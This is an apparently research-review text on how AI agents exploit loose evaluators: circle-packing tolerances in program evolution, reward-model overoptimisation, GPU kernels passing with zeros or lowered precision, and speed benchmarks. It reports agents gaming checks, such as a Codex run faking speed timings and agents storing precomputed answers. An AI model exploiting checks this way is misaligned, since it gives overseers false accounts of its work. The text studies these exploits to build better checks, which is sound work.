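Many program-evolution systems choose parents by rank, so the size of a program's lead makes no difference. Ishibashi and colleagues used OpenEvolve's official settings, which draw 70 per cent of parents from the top fifth of the programs. The settings allow five separate populations, called islands, of at most five programs each. If the rule applies within an island, the top fifth is a single program, which becomes the parent of about seven in ten new candidates there, even if it leads by only a billionth. After every 50 programs, the system copies the top scorers to neighbouring islands, so a successful exploit soon spreads unless something like Ishibashi and colleagues' reviewing agent removes it.

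The "greedy" method that Xing and colleagues tested goes further and always uses the highest-scoring program as the parent. Once a program with an inflated score ranks first, every later program descends from it.

Selection also favours keeping the exploit. The language model edits the parent's code, so lines that inflate the radii remain unless an edit happens to remove them. In the 26-circle problem, a child without those lines scores 13 millionths lower, and late in a search hardly any candidate has a genuine gain large enough to make up the difference.

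Some selection rules are less sensitive. Poudel and colleagues' version of OpenEvolve gives higher-scoring and more recent programs a better chance of becoming parents. Two programs with almost equal scores have almost equal chances under that rule, so a lead of 13 millionths would hardly matter. But the system also sorts its programs into groups by length and type and keeps only the best scorer in each group, so any lead within a group is enough to determine which program is kept.

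Picking the best result at the end has the same effect as picking the best parent. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a cloud-scheduling task, CloudCast, where the best genuine programs scored about 0.01 and those that cheated typically scored above 0.015. One cheating program searched the running code for the evaluator's own functions and used them to test candidate answers. This is cruder than exploiting a tolerance, but it affects selection in the same way. The top scorer would probably have been a cheat, so the researchers discarded every score above 0.015.

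A published record adds pressure because a tiny difference in score can then separate success from failure. Discovery Loop's prompt lists the best-known value for every problem, and other systems include AlphaEvolve's sum for 26 circles in theirs. If the best-known packing of 26 circles is optimal, no strictly feasible packing can beat it, but one that uses the tolerance can. The record doesn't change how the evaluator ranks programs, so it can only influence what the language model proposes and what researchers report. The effect on proposals is plausible, but these experiments don't isolate it. The effect on reporting is easier to see. Xing and colleagues complain that most papers report only the best of many runs. If several runs find the same packing and one of them inflates it, such a paper will report the inflated score.

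### When score and quality part

Researchers who train language models on human preferences have long studied a similar pattern, called over-optimisation. Human judgements are expensive, so developers train a reward model to predict them and then optimise the language model for the reward model's score. The score and the true quality rise together at first, then diverge as the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

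The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A fixed "gold" reward model replaced human judges, and other reward models, the proxies, were trained on its judgements. The researchers optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score as the language model moved away from its starting point. They measured that distance by the divergence $K$, which is zero when the original and optimised language models give the same answers with the same probabilities. The gold score first rose in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$ and later stalled or fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

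Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why the genuine gains run out. In their mathematical model, the true improvement cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy, $\sigma$ measures how much the quality of answers varies, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. At first $K$ is the smaller term, and more optimisation allows more improvement. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Extra data raises the limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 38 per cent if $p$ is close to 1. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons,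 a formula of this shape explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

A tolerance exploit produces a milder version of this curve. The geometry of the problem, rather than a shortage of data, limits genuine gains, and past that limit the true quality stays level instead of falling. The false gain also cannot exceed $B$, whereas nobody knows in advance how much a reward model's errors can raise the score.

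A small example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows how the rarity of a flaw affects its timing. A model can give five answers, and the evaluator badly overrates two poor ones that the model gives only 4 per cent of the time. The system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper's probabilities and ratings lead to these averages:

| Answers drawn | Score | True quality |
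|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.290 |
| 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

With eight draws, the system usually finds a good answer and rarely draws the worst of the overrated ones. With a hundred, it nearly always draws an overrated answer, and the true quality of the answer it selects is lower than with no selection.

### Exploits that appear at once

In the second version of that example, the evaluator overrates a worthless answer that the model gives half the time. With just two draws, the score rises from 0.751 to 0.847 while the true quality falls from 0.309 to 0.179. Quality doesn't improve first, because the overrated answer is common enough to affect the first comparison. Some numerical checks have flaws of this kind. For example, if every correct output is smaller than the tolerance, a GPU program that returns only zeros passes at the first attempt.

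An agent can also run out of genuine gains early because it is too weak to find them. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports that during training on difficult machine-learning tasks, the reward of some models, particularly the smaller ones, quickly levelled off at a very low value. A typical hack was to shuffle the sample submission that came with a task and hand it in. Much better solutions existed, but these models couldn't find them. For the two-source model, therefore, only the improvement within the agent's reach matters, and it may be close to nothing from the start.

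Evidence from longer programming tasks is mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests of individual features, withheld tests that combined those features, and measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. The typical gap was above zero throughout the search, and for two of the three agents, Codex and Claude Code, it started smaller and clearly grew in the later steps. The growth fits the idea that exploits follow genuine gains, but the initial gap does not. The gap is also a loose measure of hacking, since an agent that honestly tries to build a database but gets the interactions between features wrong would also show one.

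More selection doesn't always bring more reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a series of agents, each a rewritten version of an earlier one. The researchers selected the agents for their results on other tasks, then had them speed up GPU code in isolation and checked whether the gains survived in real training runs. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55 per cent (21 of 38 test cases) for the first agent to 39 and then 32 per cent (12 of 38) for later ones. Because the selection used other tasks, an agent gained no advantage in it from exploiting the GPU speed test.

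## Output tolerances in GPU code benchmarks

In GPU code benchmarks, an agent rewrites a slow but working routine to run faster, and the evaluator accepts the new routine if its output is within a set tolerance of the original's. The agent can exploit this tolerance by skipping part of the calculation or calculating less precisely, which makes the routine faster. Unlike in circle packing, the gain is therefore not limited to a small multiple of the tolerance. One faulty routine scored a 283-fold speedup while staying within its tolerance.

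### The task and the comparison rule

A kernel is a routine that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), such as one that multiplies two matrices. AI models spend most of their computing time in kernels, so faster kernels make them cheaper to train and run. The standard benchmark is KernelBench, whose problems are short reference programs in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The agent writes a replacement for each program in a GPU language such as CUDA or Triton. The evaluator runs both programs on the same random inputs, compares their outputs and times the replacement.

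Speed counts only if the outputs match. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a language model to write kernels and gave each correct one the score

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},$$

where the two $T$s are running times. An incorrect kernel scored zero. A correct kernel that takes half as long as the baseline scores 2.3. The size of the error doesn't appear in the formula, so a kernel that barely passes the comparison scores as much as an equally fast one that is accurate to the last digit.

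The usual comparison rule, which every number in the output has to satisfy, is

$$|\text{output} - \text{reference}| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol} \cdot |\text{reference}|.$$

The absolute tolerance, atol, allows the same fixed error for every number. The relative tolerance, rtol, allows an additional error proportional to the reference value, because larger numbers have larger rounding errors. Without atol, the rule would allow almost no error where the reference is close to zero.

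*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that KernelBench sets both its absolute and relative tolerances to $10^{-4}$ for 32-bit numbers and $10^{-2}$ for 16-bit numbers. Under the 16-bit setting, an output may differ from a reference value of 100 by up to 1.01 and from a value of 1 by up to 0.02. It may differ from a value of 0.001 by about 0.01, which is ten times the value itself.

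### When an output of zeros passes

If a program returns zero everywhere, its error equals the reference value, and the rule becomes

$$|\text{reference}| \le \frac{\text{atol}}{1 - \text{rtol}}.$$

With the 16-bit setting, the right-hand side is about 0.0101. An output of all zeros passes whenever no correct value is larger than that.

One of KernelBench's problems is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so the average share is about $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. The 16-bit tolerance is about 4,000 times that average. Even the 32-bit tolerance is 25 times the largest correct value, $4.02 \times 10^{-6}$.

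Agarwal and colleagues checked the first 60 problems at KernelBench's simplest level and found that an output of zeros would pass four of them with the 16-bit tolerance and two with the 32-bit tolerance. They excluded all four from their success rates.

Two softmax kernels in the study passed because of the same weakness, though no kernel returned only zeros. One divided each row into chunks of 1,024 entries and applied softmax to each chunk separately. This avoids summing the whole row, but each chunk then sums to 1, so the row sums to 384 instead of 1. The entries were 384 times too large, but they were only about 0.001, so the error was within the 16-bit tolerance. They would have failed under the 32-bit tolerance. The kernel scored a speedup of 1.741 times, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days.

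The other kernel, which scored the speedup of 283 times, wrote only 0.3 per cent of its output, and its rows summed to 0.0026. Both figures are consistent with a program that computed 1,024 entries of each row correctly and left out the rest. The researchers investigated it only because no softmax kernel could physically run that fast.

These were two cases in 879 evaluations. But only a few of the problems had outputs small enough for this to work, so the rate on those problems must have been much higher. Both kernels were sampled at a temperature of 0.8, without any training or search that rewarded speed. They were probably plain mistakes that looked like records because the loose check accepted them.

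The proposed repair is to measure the error relative to the size of the whole output:

$$\frac{\lVert \text{output} - \text{reference} \rVert}{\lVert \text{reference} \rVert} < 0.02,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares. An output of zeros has a relative error of exactly 1, fifty times the limit, however small the correct values are. Agarwal and colleagues also compare the share of the output that the kernel wrote with the share that is non-zero in the reference, and they test known properties, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. They say that any one of these checks detects both kernels. That seems wrong for the share of output written, since the chunked softmax must have filled all 384 chunks for its rows to sum to 384.

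The same flaw is easy to reintroduce. When the researchers wrote their own benchmark of 12 kernels for recommender systems, the largest correct value in one problem was 0.0125, barely above the 16-bit tolerance. They rescaled the data until the largest value in every problem was at least 38.9 times the tolerance. At first, their stricter checker wrongly reported errors of about 140 per cent for three correct kernels, because it had given the candidate and the reference different random weights.

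### Computing at lower precision

A more common way to use the tolerance is to calculate with fewer digits than the task asks for. A 32-bit floating-point number (fp32) has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The two common 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, have 11 and 8 binary digits. They take up half the memory, and GPUs can usually multiply them much faster. An agent can convert 32-bit inputs to 16 bits, do the calculation in that format and convert the result back, so that the output looks like that of a 32-bit program.

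KernelBench's 32-bit tolerance is often loose enough for code that computes in fp16 to pass. Rounding a number below one half to fp16 changes it by at most 0.00012, which is always within the tolerance. Longer calculations round many times, so their accumulated error may exceed the tolerance, but it may also stay within it on the particular inputs that the evaluator uses.

*SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark that NVIDIA released in March 2026, has the best count of how often agents exploit output tolerances by lowering numerical precision. It ran an optimising agent on problems from 124 AI models and checked the submissions with runtime tests and a language model that read the code. These checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent of the total. Of these, 259 lowered the precision, or 6.4 per cent of all submissions. Most of the others tampered with the timing or reused cached results. The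 counts are estimates of how often agents cheated, because they depend on what the checks could detect and would miss a lower-precision kernel that looked harmless.

Lower precision is often legitimate. Many AI models work well with 16-bit arithmetic, and 33 of the 235 problems in *SOL-ExecBench* specify 8-bit or 4-bit calculations. Even in 32-bit problems, the benchmark permits lower precision if the input and output formats match the specification and the result is within a tight tolerance, because some of these problems don't need all 32 bits.

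Lowering the precision breaks the task when the user needs the accuracy that the output format implies. For example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048 in fp16, so a program that adds up ones in fp16 is exact on a short list but never gets past 2,048 on a long one. Kernels therefore often read 16-bit inputs but keep the running total in 32 bits. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) audited machine-written kernels that another system had already accepted. Of the kernels they could test for this, 13.8 per cent had dropped the 32-bit total.

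Lower precision also distorts speed comparisons. If a 16-bit kernel beats a 32-bit baseline, much of the gain may come from the format, and the baseline could have had that part of the gain with a change of setting. *MKEvolve* (Yoo, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds large kernels from separately tested parts, avoided one version of this problem by switching off TF32 for both the reference and the candidates. TF32 is a mode in which NVIDIA's GPUs multiply 32-bit numbers using fewer digits.

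### Why no single tolerance works

A stricter tolerance would catch more of these kernels, but it would also reject correct ones. Two correct programs can add the same numbers in a different order and round differently, and the size of the difference depends on the operation and the inputs. Yoo and colleagues measured the largest errors of correct GPU programs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error was at most $7 \times 10^{-9}$ for softmax but up to 0.001 for a convolution. In bf16, a matrix multiplication was off by up to 0.5. The scale of the inputs mattered even more. The error of one 32-bit matrix multiplication was about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ with inputs of around 0.01 and as much as 0.9 with inputs between −100 and 100.

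The researchers then planted bugs in two building blocks of language models. An attention block lets each word in a text draw on the earlier ones, and a feed-forward block then processes each word separately. They ran the correct version and each faulty version 20 times in bf16 and compared the final outputs at several fixed tolerances.

For the attention block, an atol of 0.001 rejected all 20 correct outputs. An atol of 0.01 accepted all 20 but missed two of the five bugs in every run. That setting worked best for attention, but it rejected all 20 correct outputs for the feed-forward block. An atol of 0.1 accepted the feed-forward outputs, but it missed two of the six bugs in every run and caught a third in only 5 of 20 runs.

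Some of the missed bugs are shortcuts that an agent optimising for speed might well take. One, missed in both blocks, keeps the running total of a matrix multiplication in bf16. Another replaces GELU, a function in the feed-forward block, with a simpler approximation.

Developers often respond to false alarms by loosening their tests. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, set both tolerances to 0.5 and missed a bug that corrupted outputs. A test in the library Liger-Kernel uses an atol of 10,000.

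### Better references and calibrated tolerances

Several studies from 2026 replace parts of this procedure, starting with the reference. The rounding errors in a 16-bit reference can be larger than the candidate's. In Shi's example from Liger-Kernel, the kernel returned 0.00146484 for one output value, the PyTorch reference in bf16 returned 0.0018158, and a 64-bit calculation gave 0.00146491. The kernel was almost exactly right and the reference was 24 per cent too high, but PyTorch's default check rejects the kernel's result. That check rejected 24 per cent of all correct Liger-Kernel runs in the study. A 64-bit reference removes this source of error and allows a tighter tolerance.

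*SOL-ExecBench* sets the atol for its 16-bit and 32-bit problems from measurements. It runs the reference repeatedly on random inputs, finds the atol needed to cover the variation in its outputs, and adds a margin of 25 per cent. Each workload then has its own atol and rtol, and a minimum share of entries that must match, which is also a tolerance. Yoo and colleagues describe a task from another benchmark, FlashInfer-Bench, where only 85 per cent of the entries have to match, so a kernel could in principle leave the other 15 per cent uncomputed.

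Yoo and colleagues calibrated a tolerance for every step inside a block. They ran the correct version 20 times, took the largest error at each step and added three standard deviations. A kernel failed if the error at any step exceeded that step's limit. The table lists the bf16 bugs that the best fixed tolerance missed in at least one run. The calibrated and fixed tolerances both caught the other six bugs in every run.

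| Planted bug | Caught with a fixed tolerance on the final output | Caught with a calibrated tolerance on each step |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: softmax that overflows on large values | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Attention: running total in bf16 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Feed-forward: normalisation without subtracting the mean | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Feed-forward: approximate GELU | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
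| Feed-forward: running total in bf16 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Checking each step helps because later steps can shrink an error until it is indistinguishable from ordinary rounding error. The researchers measured the gap between the two versions as the smallest error of the faulty one minus the largest error of the correct one. If the gap is negative, no tolerance can accept every correct run and reject every faulty one. For the approximate GELU, the gap was −0.0022 at the final output but +0.016 directly after the GELU step. For the bf16 running totals, it was negative at every step, so no calibration could have reliably caught this form of precision downgrading.

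The method also needs access to the intermediate results. MKEvolve has them because it assembles kernels from separate parts, but many fast kernels save time by merging steps and never storing the results in between. With 32-bit arithmetic, checking each step made almost no difference because a fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$ already caught nearly everything. Yoo and colleagues kept KernelBench's standard tolerance for their main experiments.

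Calibrating tolerances can also cause a benchmark to reject correct kernels. Shah and Shrestha cite a study that set each tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of a correct kernel's error. The share of planted bugs detected rose from 73.2 to 82.4 per cent, but the number of correct runs rejected rose from 0 to 20 out of 1,882.

### Varied shapes and inputs

KernelBench tests each kernel with five random inputs that have fixed array dimensions. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) varied the dimensions and compared the outputs with a 64-bit reference, using a separate tolerance for each combination of operation and number format. This check passed all 15 correct kernels and rejected all 9 with planted errors of a kind that language models are known to make. With one more correct kernel and one more faulty one added, the results were the same on five types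 of GPU.

Whether one of the faulty kernels gives the right answer depends on the shape of its input. GPU programs process a row in blocks of fixed length, and the last block is often only partly full. A softmax program has to fill the empty places with −∞, because softmax adds up exponentials and $e^{-\infty} = 0$. The faulty kernel filled them with 0, and since $e^0 = 1$, each empty place added 1 to the total. The kernel is correct for rows of 256 entries, which leave no places empty, but badly wrong for rows of 3. It failed 6 of 10 tests with awkward shapes and none of 10 with regular ones.

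The comparison with the older fixed-shape check is less convincing. Sarkar reports that this check passed all the faulty kernels, including one that omitted a factor of one half and so doubled every output of GELU. KernelBench's rule would reject that kernel on inputs of ordinary magnitude, so the fixed-shape check must have been looser than KernelBench's or run on inputs very close to zero.

The values in the test arrays matter as much as their shapes. Some normalisation kernels divide a row by its typical size and add a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Shi tested a version with the constant in the wrong place. This changes the result by about one part in a million on ordinary rows, which is too little to detect in bf16, but by orders of magnitude on rows whose values are almost zero.

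### Error bounds calculated for each output

A fixed tolerance has to be loose enough for the most difficult input. Shi measured the tolerance that correct versions of one Liger-Kernel routine needed, with atol and rtol set to the same value. They needed 0.00625 for ordinary random inputs and 20 times as much, 0.125, for rows of nearly zero values. Shi's program numoracle therefore calculates a separate tolerance for every number in the output.

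For a sum of $n$ products, the limit has roughly the form

$$|\text{computed} - \text{exact}| \le \lambda \sqrt{n}\, u \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i y_i|,$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding and $\lambda$ sets how rarely a correct program may exceed the limit. The limit depends on the size of the terms, which can be much larger than their sum. If the products are 1,000 and −999, the sum is 1, but the rounding errors are those of numbers a thousand times larger. The factor $\sqrt{n}$ appears because random errors partly cancel.

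Errors that come from the same rounding don't cancel, so numoracle has to track where each one came from. Suppose a program rounds a number slightly above 1 to bf16, making an error of 1/512, then multiplies 4,096 ones by the rounded number and adds up the results. The same error enters the sum 4,096 times, and the total is off by 8. A calculation that treated the errors as independent would allow a total error of only 1.42 and reject every correct program. The limit from numoracle is 17.1.

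The user also has to write a precision plan that states the format of each stored value and running total, so that it is clear in advance whether a 16-bit shortcut is allowed. A kernel that rounds more often than the plan permits counts as incorrect, but the program can detect this only if the error exceeds the limit.

Shi tested numoracle on 13 operations from three kernel libraries. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. On one GPU it caught 116 of 124 kernels with planted faults, while four fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83. Shi also tried 400 tuned settings of atol and rtol. The best setting that kept false alarms to at most 1 per cent on every group of Liger-Kernel inputs caught 31 of 53 faulty kernels, while numoracle caught 50.

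These limits can still be exploited. In simulated correct kernels, the largest error was typically 88 per cent of the limit for a matrix multiplication but only 5 per cent for cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error used in training. A cross-entropy kernel could therefore be up to twenty times less accurate than a normal one and still pass. However the limits are calculated, any check that accepts all correct programs must also accept a faulty kernel if some correct program could have produced the same output on the same input.

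### Checks that need no tolerance

Some properties of an output are either present or absent. A correct kernel usually returns identical bytes when it runs twice on the same input, and it should return infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of 0/0) wherever the reference does. Shah and Shrestha combined checks for these properties with tests of shapes, number formats and rounding errors, and ran them on a public collection of kernels written by a language model. The collection has no separate record of correctness, so they treated 2,638 kernels with a recorded speedup as accepted by the original system.

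Of these kernels, 39.5 per cent failed a check that involves no tolerance, and 62.1 per cent failed at least one check. KernelBench's rule, with both tolerances at 0.01, accepted 1,487 kernels that failed the new checks and rejected 14 that passed them. With the stricter 32-bit setting, the rule still accepted 1,263 kernels that failed the new checks.

The figure of 39.5 per cent falls to 8.7 per cent without one test, which puts NaNs and infinities into the input and looks for them in the output. One can object that the kernels' authors never promised to handle such inputs. Shah and Shrestha reply that each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch program, and that a kernel which turns a NaN into an ordinary number hides a failure the original would have revealed. That is a good reason to want the test, but 8.7 per cent is the safer estimate of how many kernels are broken for normal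 use. When the researchers examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand, they judged 16 to be broken, 8 to depend on the choice of tolerance and 7 to be outside the scope of the check.

A second collection, from Sakana AI, gave milder results. After setting aside failures related to number formats, Shah and Shrestha found problems in 43 of 213 kernels. Most of these kernels worked only for particular shapes, and just one returned wrong values in the main test.

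The NaN test would catch the chunked softmax from KernelBench. A single NaN in a row makes the row's total NaN, so a correct softmax returns NaN for all 393,216 entries, but the chunked version does so for only 1,024 of them. An output of all zeros would also fail because it contains no NaNs. However, a kernel that secretly computes in 16 bits can return the same bytes every time and put every NaN in the right place, so catching it still requires a limit on the size of the error.

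## Speed benchmarks with a minimum quality

When a speed benchmark sets a minimum quality score, an agent can raise its speed score by trading away surplus quality until its system barely passes. Contestants in a well-known race to train language models do this openly. But in a benchmark where coding agents sped up a language-model server, almost no honest run scored near the minimum quality. Chance also affects which systems pass, because many systems whose true quality is slightly too low will pass a test of a few hundred questions.

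### Trading quality for speed

With a quality $q$ and a pass mark $q_{\min}$, the scoring rule is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \text{speed} & \text{if } q \ge q_{\min}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Many changes make a language model faster but slightly worse. An engineer can store its weights with fewer digits (quantisation), remove some layers or stop its training early. Suppose a model scores 80 on a test with a pass mark of 76, and each point given up makes it 3 per cent faster. An agent gains about 12 per cent in speed by giving up four points, but gets no credit if it gives up a fifth point. The pass mark is then an active constraint, and its shadow price (the speed gained by lowering it one point) is 3 per cent.

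Whether this counts as an exploit depends on why the designer chose that minimum score. If users are content with a score of 76, the agent has given them what they asked for. If the designer wanted a model as good as the original and set the minimum lower only to allow for measurement error, the agent has used that allowance to gain speed.

### InferenceBench's 95 per cent rule

In *InferenceBench* (2026), a coding agent gets a language model, one GPU and two hours to build a server that answers requests as fast as possible. The server must also answer 500 multiple-choice questions at least 95 per cent as accurately as an unoptimised server. The score is the speedup over the unoptimised server, or 1 if the agent's server fails the accuracy test.

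In one case the plain server answered 128 questions correctly, so the minimum was 121.6, or 122 in practice. Each question has ten options, so guessing alone would get about 50 right. The rule therefore let a server lose 6 of the 78 correct answers above the guessing level, or nearly 8 per cent.

One server, built by OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, passed with exactly the minimum score of 122 but reported a false speed of 6.4 nanoseconds per token, about half a million times faster than the best agent's average of 3.41 milliseconds. The run's files showed that it had subverted the speed measurement. The quality test could not catch this because it checked answers to multiple-choice questions, while the speed test used other requests. A separate check, in which a language model reads each run's files and logs, caught it and flagged 11 of 180 runs in total. The score of 122 was probably a coincidence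 rather than a deliberate trade of quality for speed, since the agent had never seen the questions in the final test and could not have aimed for that number.

The other runs do not cluster near the minimum quality threshold. When the researchers rescored them with thresholds between 60 and 95 per cent, the same 117 runs passed at every threshold. At 97 per cent, 116 passed, so only one honest run scored between 95 and 97 per cent. The 23 runs that failed almost certainly scored below 60 per cent, which suggests that their servers were broken rather than tuned slightly too far.

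A likely reason is that the agents searched very little. In 92 per cent of runs they tried at most one set of non-default server settings, which is too few to find where quality falls below the minimum. They also missed genuine speedups. The best agent averaged a speedup of 8.08 times, while an ordinary automated search over the settings reached 11.53 times in the same two hours. A more thorough optimiser might well end up closer to the minimum quality.

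More time did not make the agents more thorough. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had eight hours instead of two, its average speedup fell from 3.37 to 3.24, partly because more of its final servers failed or were flagged for reward hacking.

### The training speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model on eight H100 GPUs until its validation loss is 3.28 or lower, and the fastest program holds the record. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. At a loss of 3.28, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

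A contestant who finds a way to lower the loss gains nothing until they use the improvement to shorten training. In a typical example from *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), three students added an adjustable gate to the model's attention layers, which improved training enough for them to cut 30 steps and lower the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds. This is legitimate, because the purpose of the contest is to reach a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible.

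*Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) applied program evolution to the same problem. OpenAI's o3, run in a modified version of OpenEvolve, wrote about 900 programs, starting from the leading human program of August 2025. That program took 175.2 seconds and reached a loss of 3.2797. The best evolved program took 172.68 seconds and reached a loss of 3.280. Its main change was to store large weight matrices in 16 bits, the same kind of shortcut that agents use in GPU code. The evaluator supplied its own data and loss function to prevent tampering, but programs could still gain speed by accepting a higher loss.

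The evolved program appears to have used up the 0.0003 by which its predecessor beat the target. That fits the incentive, although the search also slightly rewarded lower loss by ranking programs on step time multiplied by loss. But the evidence is thin. The human record before the 175.2-second program also had a loss of 3.280, so finishing at the boundary wasn't new. The published figures don't show how much of the 2.5 seconds came from the extra loss rather than from faster arithmetic. A loss printed as 3.280 could also be as high as 3.2805, which would miss the target.

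The time of 172.68 seconds was also not clearly a record. The official list already had a time of 169 seconds in July 2025, though times from different machines are hard to compare.

### The rule on repeated runs

Two training runs of the same program end with slightly different losses because training involves random choices. The speedrun therefore judges a program by its mean loss across runs. As of October 2025, the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) require a contestant to submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the mean loss is at most 3.28. Roughly, a program whose true mean was above 3.28 would produce such good results less than 1 per cent of the time.

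The rules waive this test for changes that make the computer work more efficiently without changing the learning method. The waiver was added after the February 2025 version of *Modded-NanoGPT* and soon caused trouble. One record holder ran the statistics anyway and found that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had a mean loss of 3.281. None of the four had needed a test. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, let the records stand, and thinks he caused the problem when he changed how the program converts its last layer to 8-bit numbers.

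Nobody had tried to exploit the waiver, but an optimiser could. Records 23 and 24 each beat the previous one by less than a second, so the small amount of time saved by training slightly worse could be enough to set a record. An obvious way to do this is to use a lower-precision number format, which a contestant can present as a pure efficiency change even though it may affect the loss.

### The weight-difference limit in RE-Bench

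In one task from RE-Bench, METR's collection of research-engineering tasks, the agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The result counts only if the trained weights stay close to those from the original script. The sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights (the L1 norm) must be below 5.3.

An agent could exploit this limit by skipping more and more of the training until its weights differed from the reference weights by just under 5.3. The known hacks are much cruder. METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* reports that agents hacked this task in all 21 runs, typically by computing the answer in advance and storing it so that the script seemed very fast. A stored copy of the reference weights has a difference of zero, so it doesn't need the tolerance.

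*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes an honest attempt at the same kind of task. The agent increased the batch size (the number of examples the model learns from at once), and the weights moved too far from the reference. It later found a valid solution by trial and error. The limit on how far the weights could move ruled out some speedups, but this does not show that the final solution was close to that limit.

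### Passing by luck

A pass mark applies to measured quality, which includes luck. Consider a server with a true accuracy of 23 per cent, which averages 115 correct answers out of 500 when it needs 122. If each answer is correct with probability 0.23, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the score is

$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.23 \times 0.77} \approx 9.4.$$

The mark is only about 0.7 standard deviations above the average, and the server passes about 24 per cent of the time. If an agent makes ten independent attempts and keeps any that passes, its chance of success is

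$$1 - (1 - 0.24)^{10} \approx 0.94.$$

The same calculation for other servers gives these results:

| True average out of 500 | Passes in one attempt | Passes at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 4% | 31% |
| 110 | 11% | 68% |
| 115 | 24% | 94% |
| 120 | 43% | over 99% |
| 128 | 75% | over 99% |

The last row shows a server as good as the original model. With a fixed pass mark of 122 and new questions on each attempt, even that server fails one attempt in four, so the designer cannot simply raise the mark to exclude worse servers that pass by luck.

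These figures assume that the mark stays at 122, that every attempt has the same true accuracy and that failed attempts carry no penalty. They also assume that the attempts are independent, which is the least realistic assumption. A server that always gives the same answers gets the same score on the same questions, so the agent has to change something to get another chance, such as a quantisation setting that alters a few borderline answers. Versions of the same server still share most of their answers, so trying ten of them gives the agent a lower chance of passing than ten independent attempts would.

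Luck also matters less if the original model answers the same questions, as it does in *InferenceBench*. An easy set of questions then raises the pass mark along with the server's score, and the only questions that add noise are those that only one of them gets right. If there are about 40 of those, the chance of passing falls from 24 to about 15 per cent. At least one of ten independent attempts would still pass about 80 per cent of the time.

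### Fresh questions, more data and safety margins

Fresh questions remove the benefit of choosing a lucky version. The best of ten independent attempts by the 115-point server would score about 129 on average, slightly more than the original model. On fresh questions, the chosen version would average 115 again and have a 24 per cent chance of passing. *InferenceBench* uses different questions for development and the final test, and counts failed runs towards an agent's average. But fresh questions offer little protection if the agent can retake the final test, because each new set gives it another chance to pass.

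Using more questions reduces the chance of a pass. With 5,000 questions and a pass mark of 1,220, the same server passes about 1 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten attempts passes about 10 per cent of the time.

A confidence margin requires a system to beat the mark by more than luck could easily explain. A server would need about 145 correct answers out of 500 to give 99 per cent confidence that its true accuracy is above the mark. The original model averages 128, so it would nearly always fail. If the mark is fixed in advance, a test with this margin needs about 18,000 questions for the original model to pass 95 per cent of the time. A margin is practical only when the measurement error is small compared with the quality loss the designer will accept.

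The speedrun can get that precision by repeating short training runs. Suppose a program's true mean loss is 3.281 and its runs have a standard deviation of 0.0015 (an illustrative figure). One run in four would meet the 3.28 target by luck, so a contestant who could submit the best of ten would nearly always succeed. Under the p < 0.01 rule, ten runs with that spread must average about 0.0013 below the target, which this program has practically no chance of doing. Even a program with a true mean of exactly 3.28 would pass only once in a hundred submissions.

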